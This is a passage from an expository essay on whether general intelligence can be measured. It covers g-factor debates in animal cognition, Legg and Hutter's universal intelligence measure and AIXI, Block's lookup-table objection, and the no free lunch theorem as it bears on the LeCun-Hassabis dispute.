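Burkart and colleagues argue that separate modules would not produce a stable factor across species, because each species would have its own set, suited to its own problems, and would do well in some areas and badly in others. They add that specific skills need little brain tissue, so a factor made only of modules should not be closely related to brain size. The factor found across species correlates with performance on self-control tests from an independent study, although that comparison covered only 11 groups of primates.

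Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), replying in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that Burkart and colleagues confuse how mental processes work with how scores vary. They regard general intelligence as a statistical abstraction that implies nothing about how minds evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, make a similar objection and also question ranking species by cognitive ability. The simulations of human test scores support the objection they share, since a factor can arise without a single capacity. But Burkart and colleagues do not rely on the factor alone. They want researchers to test whether it predicts flexible behaviour, such as applying a solution learned in one domain to another, and they acknowledge that nobody has done this properly in primates.

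Motivation can also distort comparisons. Female marmosets and tamarins have outperformed males at solving problems, but females are also more motivated by food, while males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the animals were paying attention, the males did just as well. A difference between two species could have a similar explanation, but that is much harder to check when the species also differ in eyesight, hands and temperament.

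The choice of tasks also favours some animals. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in humans, according to *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History. Even the number of hiding places in a memory test can matter. If there are only two, an animal that guesses still gets food half the time, and many seem content with that. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys show better memory when there are more places.

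### The memory of food-storing birds

Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in thousands of places. It finds many of them months later, sometimes under snow, largely by remembering where they are relative to landmarks.

In 1995, Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and colleagues tested whether this reflects better memory in general. They compared nutcrackers with three species of jay, most of which depend less on stored food. A bird saw a spot light up on a screen and, after a delay, had to peck at a different location to get a reward. The nutcrackers did best. When the birds had to remember a colour instead of a location, the order of the species changed and the nutcrackers lost their advantage.

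Differences within a species also suggest separate adaptations. Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton (2002) compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska, where winters are harsh, with others from Colorado. Under the same laboratory conditions, the Alaskan birds stored more food, found it more accurately and did better on another spatial task, but not on a similar task with colours. They also had a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. A general advantage in learning should have helped with the colour task as well.

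The nutcracker's memory can still be measured and compared with a chimpanzee's, for example by counting how many locations each animal remembers and for how long. It is harder to add the result to a score for general ability. A battery with one easy spatial test would hide the bird's advantage, since many species would get full marks, while a battery with ten demanding ones might put it ahead of the apes. Researchers can't work out from the birds' performance how many such tests a fair battery should contain.

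Tasks labelled "spatial" may require different abilities. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) compared ravens with apes on an adapted version of the primate battery. The ravens did about as well as adult apes on quantities, causality and social tasks, but not on the spatial ones, even though ravens store food. Those spatial tasks largely involve tracking food as someone moves it or the cups hiding it, which is quite different from remembering where one buried it.

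### Can species be ranked?

A rough ranking of primates is defensible for the problems researchers have given them. Great apes usually do better than lemurs on a wide range of tasks, so most reasonable weightings of those tasks would rank the apes higher. The ranking is less certain for more closely related primates. Amici and colleagues found no clear gap between monkeys and apes on several tasks, including spatial memory.

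Some species can't be ranked against each other without deciding how much weight to give each ability. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, found that bonobos were better at problems that required understanding others, while chimpanzees were better with tools and physical causes, so neither species ranks above the other on both. In the original comparison with chimpanzees, two-year-old children did equally well on physical tasks and better on social ones, so they rank at least as high as chimpanzees however the two kinds of task are weighted.

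Such disagreements are likely to be common among more distantly related animals, because species with different bodies and ways of life face different problems. Anyone who ranks a nutcracker against a chimpanzee by overall intelligence has to decide how much weight to give to remembering thousands of hiding places and how much to using a tool.

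## Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on which tasks people chose, so they asked what any agent needs in order to be intelligent.

### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter began with ten existing definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, such as the capacity to profit by experience, the ability to solve new problems, and dealing effectively with one's surroundings. All concern an individual facing an outside situation. Words such as "profit" and "effectively" imply that the individual has a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that the situation is partly unknown. Legg and Hutter (2005) combined these ideas in one sentence in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*. In their slightly shorter 2007 version, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in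 a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter deliberately left abstract thinking out of their definition, because someone would then have to define that too. They also chose to ignore how much computing an agent needs. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. They wanted an absolute score, unlike an IQ, which compares a person with a reference group. For machines, that group would change as technology improved.

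### The symbols

The agent is π (pi), a rule that gives the probability of each possible action given everything that has happened so far. An environment is μ (mu), a similar rule for observations and rewards. In the game with two fair coins, under μ, a guess of 1 has a one-in-two chance of a reward, and guesses of 0 and 2 each have a one-in-four chance. The value, V(π, μ), is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

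This total needs a limit. An agent that earned 0.9 in every round for ever and one that earned 0.2 would both collect an infinite amount, so their totals would not show which was better. Researchers often solve this by discounting, which means counting each round's reward slightly less than the one before. With a discount of 5% per round, an agent gains little by planning more than about 20 rounds ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and Legg and Hutter did not want to fix a horizon because some task will always need a longer one.

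They therefore admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. One environment might offer up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Every value then lies between 0 and 1. Early rewards must still be weighed against late ones, but that weighting is now part of each environment, so some environments favour an agent that settles quickly and others one that explores first.

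The environments must also be computable, meaning that a program could calculate their probabilities. Coin tosses qualify because a program can give the odds without predicting the next toss. Without this condition, some environments would have no finite description, and nobody could use them to test an agent. Legg and Hutter consider the restriction mild, since a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

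### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then gives 58.

Reasoning this way can still end badly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets a note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note a sensible player will say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A dim player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want the sensible player to do better on average, so they give more weight to environments with simple rules than to those with hidden exceptions.

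Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

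K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of K bits has a weight of 2^(−K). (A different reference machine would give different lengths, and could change the ranking of agents.) The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards.

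Legg and Hutter (2006) point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that this sum, Υ, is also the agent's expected reward in a single mixed environment. In the mixture, each environment is selected at random with a probability equal to its weight, and the agent acts without knowing which one it is in. The weights add up to less than 1, so sometimes no environment is selected and the reward is zero.

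The weights depend on how long an environment's rules are, not on how hard it is to earn a reward there. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that has very elaborate rules but is easy, because the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. Conversely, a short program can define a very hard problem, such as factoring large numbers, and that problem would have a relatively large weight.

### An example with three environments

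Suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/128.

| Agent | Value in 2-bit environment | Value in 4-bit environment | Value in 7-bit environment | Υ | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.40 |
| Perfect only in the 7-bit environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.33 |
| Perfect only in the 2-bit environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.33 |
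| Perfect in the 4-bit and 7-bit environments | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.67 |

The generalist's Υ is 0.6/4 + 0.5/16 + 0.1/128, or about 0.182. This is far higher than the Υ of the specialist in the 7-bit environment, but lower than that of the specialist in the 2-bit environment, even though the latter earns nothing in the other two. The agent that has mastered two of the three environments has the highest plain average, but its Υ is less than half the generalist's.

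The formula therefore weights success by the simplicity of the environment and gives no separate credit for breadth. Mastering one 2-bit environment adds as much to Υ as mastering 32 different 7-bit ones. But no agent can get close to the maximum without doing well in most of the environments that carry substantial weight, so a very high Υ, unlike a middling one, is evidence of breadth across simple environments.

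*Intelligence via ultrafilters* criticises this bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but according to the paper, Υ depends almost entirely on performance in those of 100 bits or less. The exact cut-off is debatable, because complex environments are extremely numerous, although each has very little weight. But the weights have a finite total, so there must be some cut-off beyond which an agent's performance hardly affects its score, even though infinitely many environments lie beyond it.

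### From random behaviour to a chess computer to AIXI

Legg and Hutter rank several agents without calculating their scores. They put a random agent at the bottom because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue would also score very low. It excels at chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to specify, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue does poorly at almost everything else. Legg told Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, that he and Hutter were trying to define a wider concept than intelligence in the human sense, with human intelligence as a special case.

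Deep Blue's low score fits the idea that intelligence requires adaptability, but the score is low partly because chess is complex, not only because Deep Blue is narrow. An equally narrow program could score much higher if its one skill suited a very simple environment.

Legg and Hutter rank a basic learner above Deep Blue. The learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It can learn simple patterns in many environments, including some where Deep Blue would fail.

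A longer memory helps in an environment that rewards the agent for switching between two actions. The basic learner can't discover this rule because its table doesn't include its previous action, but a learner that remembers the last two rounds can. Planning helps in another environment, a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every round, while climbing gives none but lets the agent slide down for a larger reward in the next round. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting. A learner that looks only one reward ahead will usually rest, while one that looks two ahead will climb.

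These rankings are plausible, but the arguments for them are informal. A learner with a longer memory has more situations to tell apart and needs more experience of each, so it may learn more slowly where a short memory would have been enough. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher Υ. They also don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

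AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest on this measure. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it as an extension of work by Ray Solomonoff, who found an optimal way to predict data from an unknown computable source. AIXI also has to choose actions. In each round it considers every program that fits its experience so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then works out which plan has the highest expected reward and takes the first step of that plan.

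If the three environments above were the only ones, AIXI would start by giving them weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/128. Suppose that in the first round the 2-bit environment rewards pressing a left button, the other two give the same reward for pressing a right one, and the choice has no later effects. AIXI presses left, because the 2-bit environment's weight of 0.25 is more than the other two's combined weight of about 0.07. If no reward comes, it rules out the 2-bit environment and treats the 4-bit one as eight times as likely as the 7-bit one.

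AIXI has the highest possible Υ because it maximises the same weighted average that Υ measures. AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the formula, since Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking that Hutter had designed around AIXI. They also cite proofs that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that badly chosen starting weights can prevent this.

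Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish running. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as more a theory or definition than an algorithm. He also points out that a robot controlled by AIXI would start with almost no knowledge of our world, and without a teacher it would run out of battery.

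The agent with the highest Υ can be helpless at first, because Υ counts the reward an agent earns over its whole life in many environments. For this reason, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, compare AIXI with a method for training language models rather than a finished model. They add that a more specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

### One dimension by construction

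Υ is one-dimensional because it is a sum, and a sum would give one number even if success in one environment had nothing to do with success in another. Decathletes likewise get a single score for ten events, even if the best sprinters are poor at throwing the discus, because the organisers have decided how to add up the points.

Legg and Hutter defined Υ as a single number, so no set of results could show that it has two dimensions, and the single number is no evidence that agents differ along a single dimension. By contrast, researchers estimate g from a population's scores, and those scores may not yield a general factor, as in Thurstone's first study and some studies of animals.

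A test's loading on g depends on how the tests correlate in a particular group, while an environment's weight in Υ depends on the length of a program. An agent's Υ therefore doesn't depend on how many other agents exist or what they can do. This is an advantage when comparing very different machines, and is what Legg and Hutter wanted from an absolute measure.

But one can infer little from a middling Υ about what an agent can do. In the three-environment example, an agent that earned 0.73 in the 2-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would tie with the generalist. One could tell the two apart from their separate values, but not from the sum. In their list of desirable properties for an intelligence measure, Legg and Hutter themselves say that the result should be a single number "or perhaps a vector" (a list of numbers), depending on one's view of intelligence.

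Legg and Hutter also co-wrote the 2026 report, which uses the measure less literally. Genewein and colleagues take from it the idea of a continuum of intelligence that ends with AIXI, and suggest that the tasks could be limited to those of current or future human interest. They also expect that real systems may have jagged profiles, well above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

### Does it matter that nobody can calculate it?

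Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment μ. To find K(μ), one would have to find a program that specifies μ and show that no shorter one does. But however long one waits, some shorter programs may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter reply by distinguishing a definition from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians essentially call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can test for every possible regularity, so statisticians test for many particular ones. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests.

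That is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't help much with ranking two real agents. Suppose the three environments in the table were the first of infinitely many. They would carry about 0.32 of the weight, and the rest could carry at most 0.68 in total. Someone who had tested the generalist in all three could conclude only that its Υ was between 0.18 and 0.86, which would not show whether it ranked above an agent with a score of 0.25. More testing would narrow the range, but the tester could never work out exactly how much weight remained. Legg (2011) accepts in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

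### Block's lookup table

Υ depends only on an agent's behaviour, so it faces an objection that the philosopher Ned Block raised in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was criticising the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagined programmers listing every conversation people could type in an hour and keeping those in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters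 at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

By a rough estimate, the list would contain 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, then even an imaginary machine that has that capacity but no intelligence is a counterexample.

Legg and Hutter respond that they don't care how an agent succeeds. An agent that does well across a huge range of environments has a high Υ, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. Understanding and consciousness likewise matter to them only if they affect performance.

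Although Υ covers infinitely many environments, some of which never end, it does not exclude the table. The weights and the rewards both have finite totals, so a finite number of environments and rounds account for almost all of any agent's score. A finite table that copied AIXI's choices for enough rounds could therefore get as close to the maximum Υ as one likes. Such a table would be enormous. With ten possible perceptions in each round, it would need about 10^100 entries to cover 100 rounds.

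Whether this is a flaw depends on what we want Υ to measure. Block uses "intelligent" to mean something like having thought or reason, and he sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter want to rank agents by what they can achieve, and by that standard the table is almost as good as AIXI. But Block's argument shows that a high Υ cannot prove that an agent thinks.

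Legg and Hutter could rule out the table by penalising its size, but they refuse to make efficiency part of the definition. Block considered a similar fix, which would require a machine to avoid explosive growth in its search. He argued that anyone who adopted it would concede his point, since how a machine searches is a fact about its internal processing.

Other papers defend behavioural tests directly. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) denies that a memorising machine could pass the Turing test. Neither reply rules out a high Υ score for the table, because Legg and Hutter place no limit on an agent's internal workings, and the table's behaviour would be almost as successful as AIXI's.

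Much smaller tables, like the one in Chollet's video-game example, are a practical problem. A developer who knew a test's environments in advance could store good actions for each, and the system might then score highly even if its true Υ was much lower. Legg and Hutter recognise a related danger in their own proposal to test agents on environments in order of program length. An agent could learn the order, so they would have to reset the agent between environments.

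## What the no free lunch theorem says about general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun used chess as an example, arguing that people play it badly because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves as a computer does. Hassabis answered that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and mentioned the no free lunch theorem,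 which concerns how learning and search methods perform across all possible problems. But he claimed that in theory a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months later, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues set out the full case against general intelligence. They argue that evolution adapted people to survive in the physical world, and that people can't easily notice what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other humans, since writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult.

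They require a definition of general AI to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that each well-known definition fails at least one of these requirements. Hassabis has described general AI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can. They call this inconsistent, because a definition limited to human cognitive tasks isn't general. They reject Chollet's definition on similar grounds. They say nobody could assess whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, without an ever-growing set of tests. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in the vast range of environments it covers.

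They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal instead of general AI. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new tasks. They don't specify what makes a task useful.

They give two reasons for thinking that true generality is infeasible. One is the no free lunch theorem, which they take to mean that no single learning method is best for every problem. The other is that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many tasks.

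### The theorem and a small proof

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers methods that search for the best of a finite set of options by trying them one at a time. It proves that any two such methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided that neither tries the same option twice. For example, a method that always walks uphill is no better on average at finding the highest point in a landscape than one that always walks downhill. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples.

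For example, suppose the sky has been blue every day for 1,000 years, and someone has to predict whether it will be blue or green on each of the next two days. All four possible futures are logically consistent with the past. The table gives the share of the two days that each prediction gets right.

| What happens | Predict blue, blue | Predict blue, green | Predict green, blue | Predict green, green |
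|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue, green | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Green, blue | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Green, green | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On each day, any guess is right in two of the four futures, so every predictor is right half the time on average. Guessing by coin toss gives the same average, because it only mixes the four possible predictions. Studying the past doesn't help either, because the same four futures are possible after any past. The argument works for any number of unseen days.

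The sky example comes from *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which uses it to show how strange it is to assume equal weights. Suppose the future in which the sky is blue on both days has a weight of 0.4, and the other three have 0.2 each. Predicting blue for both days then scores 0.6 on average, and predicting green for both scores 0.4.

Unequal weights do not always make one prediction better than another. If the two futures without a change of colour have weights of 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each, all four predictions still average 0.5, because blue and green remain equally likely on each day. But a predictor who saw the first day's sky before guessing the second would be right about the second day 80% of the time, whereas seeing the first day would not help if the weights were equal.

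Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all search problems in a set are equally likely, every method performs equally well if and only if shuffling the values in any problem always gives another problem in the set. For example, a map of a landscape with its heights scrambled at random must be as likely as the original. Real landscapes do not meet this condition, since neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely that practical problems in general do.

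### Who has to justify the weights?

Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems people face are certainly not all equally likely, and that they had weighted problems equally mainly for theoretical reasons. They warned that knowing a problem has structure helps only if the method suits that structure, because a method designed for one kind may do badly on another.

Wolpert has also defended equal weights as the typical case, since averaging over all possible weightings gives the same result. But that average itself weights them all equally, so it repeats the original assumption. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) replies that equal weights need justification as much as any others.

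Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it is circular to justify unequal weights by the fact that simple patterns have usually continued in the past. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, solving a thousand problems gives no information about the next one, so past experience is evidence about future problems only if the weights are already unequal.

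Ebtekar and colleagues extend the argument to evolution. Imagine an unlimited population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that gives one of 19 answers to each of 19 questions. Each day brings a new question, and every creature that answers it wrongly dies. After three days, every survivor has answered all three questions correctly. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will answer the fourth question correctly, the same proportion as on the first day. Natural selection produces creatures that answer new questions better than chance only if some rules were more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of real evolution, because simple arrangements of molecules can compute simple rules.

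Machine learning developers often test several models on held-out data and keep the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that keeping the worst one would work equally well without an assumption about how problems relate to the models under test, and that nobody has stated this assumption formally. This shows that a successful learner always relies on something it did not get from its data.

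### How much simplicity weighting helps

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, Υ, gives more weight to simpler environments, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Lattimore and Hutter proved that simplicity weighting lets some methods do better than chance at sorting items into two classes. Their proof uses a method that answers "yes" to every new case if all the known cases were "yes". This method gains because the world in which every answer is "yes" is so simple that it keeps a substantial weight however many cases there are. They call this result "extremely weak" because it shows only that some gain exists.

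They obtained a stronger result for problems that have a simple rule. Their method picks the simplest rule that fits the known cases, and its error rate is at most about 2K/m, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true rule in bits and m is the number of known cases. With a 100-bit rule and 100,000 known cases out of a million, it would misclassify at most about 0.2% of the rest, or perhaps 1% once the constants in the full formula are included. The known cases have to be well spread. Suppose the items are the numbers from 0 to 15 and the true answer is "yes" from 8 upwards. A learner that has seen only 0 to 7 will probably conclude that the answer is always "no" and get every remaining case wrong. Nobody can run the method exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed.

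Searching is harder than classifying. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved that simplicity weighting gives some search methods an advantage, but that the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of options. The main reason is needle-in-a-haystack problems, in which one option is right and all the others are equally wrong. With a million options, any method needs about 500,000 tries on average if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere. Simplicity weighting favours these problems because they are short to describe. About 20 bits are enough to give the needle's position, while an arbitrary list of a million right and wrong options takes about a million bits.

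This result limits the advantage to a constant factor, but the factor could be enormous, so the advantage could still be large in practice. For a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, the proof guarantees only that the expected number of tries is at least about 2^(−100) times the number of options. The result also means that even the agent with the highest possible Υ will do badly in some environments that carry substantial weight.

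### Every useful measure has a bias

Bill Hibbard applied the theorem to measures of intelligence. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), he replaced Legg and Hutter's environments with finite machines that never return to the same state. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and proved that every agent then gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5, including one that acts at random.

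For any moment in any environment, the proof pairs that environment with another in the collection that differs only in the reward at that moment. Both environments are then in a state they have never been in before, so the agent has had no chance to learn about the reward and behaves identically in both up to that point. Each possible reward therefore comes up equally often across the collection, whatever the agent does.

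A measure that treats all environments alike would therefore be useless, so anyone who wants to rank agents has to favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future. This doesn't show that simplicity is the right bias. Hibbard notes that Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, whereas the programs in Υ are the questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. Weights can't keep rising with program length across an infinite collection if their total is finite, but they can across a finite one. Hibbard suggested using programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, which would produce environments more like the physical world. His proposal still requires someone to choose a bias, though it makes that bias easier to see.

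### Is real data simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the theorem has little practical force because real data is much simpler than the data it assumes. Almost all possible data sets are nearly random and can't be compressed much. A predictive model can show that real ones are different. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of 100,000 yes-or-no labels. Storing the labels directly takes 100,000 bits, but someone who has the model needs only about 47,000 bits to record which predictions were wrong. If the model takes up less than the 53,000 bits saved, the labels were not random.

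Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels in this way for many data sets. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, as images and trained neural networks designed for vision on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks predicted the labels well enough for the researchers to prove that they would do better than chance on new cases. Language models, including some that had not been trained at all, also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones.

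*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) shows how a preference for simplicity fits with the theorem. It tested neural networks on rules that assign yes or no to each of the 128 possible settings of seven switches. The networks beat chance when the true rule was simple, but under the theorem their average prediction accuracy over all 2^128 rules must be exactly one half, so they must do worse than chance on some complex rules. This shortfall can be tiny because simple rules are so rare. If one rule in a million were simple and a network predicted those perfectly, its average accuracy on the rest would have to fall only from 0.5 to 0.4999995.

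The evidence from real data is limited because researchers tend to collect and publish data sets in which they expect to find a pattern, so these are not a random sample of the world's problems. Ebtekar and colleagues also argue that the simplicity of past data can't prove that future data will be simple. That second problem applies to all learning from experience, so it gives no special reason to doubt general intelligence.

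### Can a measure be infeasible?

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no agent could be best in every environment, but Υ doesn't require such an agent. Legg and Hutter offered it as a measure for arbitrary machines, and a measure can rank limited agents even if none could reach the top of the scale. Engineers, for example, compare engines by the share of heat they turn into work, though no engine can convert all of it.

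The argument from finite energy also assumes that every task counts equally. In Υ, a finite number of environments account for almost all of the score, so an agent gains little by spreading its effort evenly over infinitely many. And a learner can spend its energy on each task as it comes up, instead of preparing for every task in advance.

Infeasibility is a better objection to a goal than to a measure, and Goldfeder and colleagues were mainly looking for a goal for AI research. A research programme aimed at excellence in every computable task would fail. Goldfeder and colleagues' requirement that a definition be measurable is a stronger objection to Υ, because nobody can calculate Υ.

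Measuring speed of learning instead of ability doesn't avoid the theorem, because the theorem applies to learners. If all possible tasks counted equally, no learner would be faster than any other on average. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by considering only tasks that humans can do or that are useful, in effect giving all other tasks zero weight. But ranking learners by speed on the tasks they include also requires weights, and they have not said how much each task matters.

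### A brain with unlimited time and memory

Hassabis's claim about the brain has a different weakness, which is that it relies on a property that laptops also have. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has unlimited memory. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand, so people are universal computers in roughly this sense. A laptop with enough extra memory is one too, whatever software it runs, so being a universal computer can't explain why a person is more intelligent than a laptop, or why one person is more intelligent than another.

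Carrying out a program is also different from learning one, because a learner has to work out the right program from examples instead of being given the instructions. Unlimited time and memory don't remove the difficulty shown by the sky example, because the proof places no limit on how long the predictor can think. Hassabis also lists data, but enough data would remove the difficulty only if it left no unseen cases to predict.

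Real brains fall far short of the ideal. Listing an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every setting of 300 switches takes 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90. Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, which is too few to store most such rules. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from this kind of limit that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but almost all possible problems are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn.

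The invention of chess and aircraft is better evidence for Hassabis's position, because it shows that people can learn and create things very different from anything their ancestors did. LeCun's point that computers play chess better than people do doesn't contradict this, because it concerns how well people do at one task, not how many tasks they can learn.

### What the two sides disagree about

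Much of the dispute is about what the word "general" means, which no experiment could settle. LeCun and his co-authors use it for competence across all possible tasks and conclude that humans lack it. Hassabis uses it for the ability to learn a very wide range of tasks, and calls competence across all tasks "universal". Both sides accept that brains are finite and partly specialised, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn a wide range of remarkable things.

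They also disagree about a factual question: how much performance a system gives up by being broad. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, and that AlphaFold made dramatic progress on protein structures by concentrating on that problem alone. They acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help each other. Goldblum and colleagues stress that one kind of neural network has replaced many specialised methods. But networks of this kind can be trained on one subject at a time, so their success doesn't show that a single trained system can match the specialists in every subject.

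The no free lunch theorem can't settle whether a general system can match specialists, because the answer depends on which tasks matter and what they have in common. In a more useful result, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a specialist can outpredict an ideal general learner only to the extent that the specialist's code already contains information about the data. A general system could close that gap if it had the same information. But their ideal learner has unlimited computing power, and a real one might still do worse because it has to share its memory among many tasks. Researchers could test whether missing information or limited memory explains the gap by giving a general system everything the specialist learned from, then checking whether the remaining gap shrinks as the general system gets larger.

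## Whether the universal measure is meaningful

Legg and Hutter's Υ gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can specify. But the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the computer it is written for. If Υ ranks the same agents differently under two reasonable reference machines, the ranking reflects the choice of machine as well as the agents.

### The invariance theorem

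Any universal computer can run programs written for another if it first loads an interpreter, a program that translates between the two. Suppose that the shortest program for some object takes 500 bits on machine A, and that an interpreter for A takes 20 bits on machine B. The interpreter followed by the 500-bit program will produce the object on B, so the shortest program on B can't be longer than 520 bits. The same argument works in the other direction. If c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, then for every object x

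|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem. The constant c depends only on the machines, so it hardly matters for an object that takes a million bits to describe, but it can matter a great deal for simple objects. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out that for any string, there is a machine on which it has a complexity of one bit. They compare this to building a long arbitrary number into a computer's hardware.

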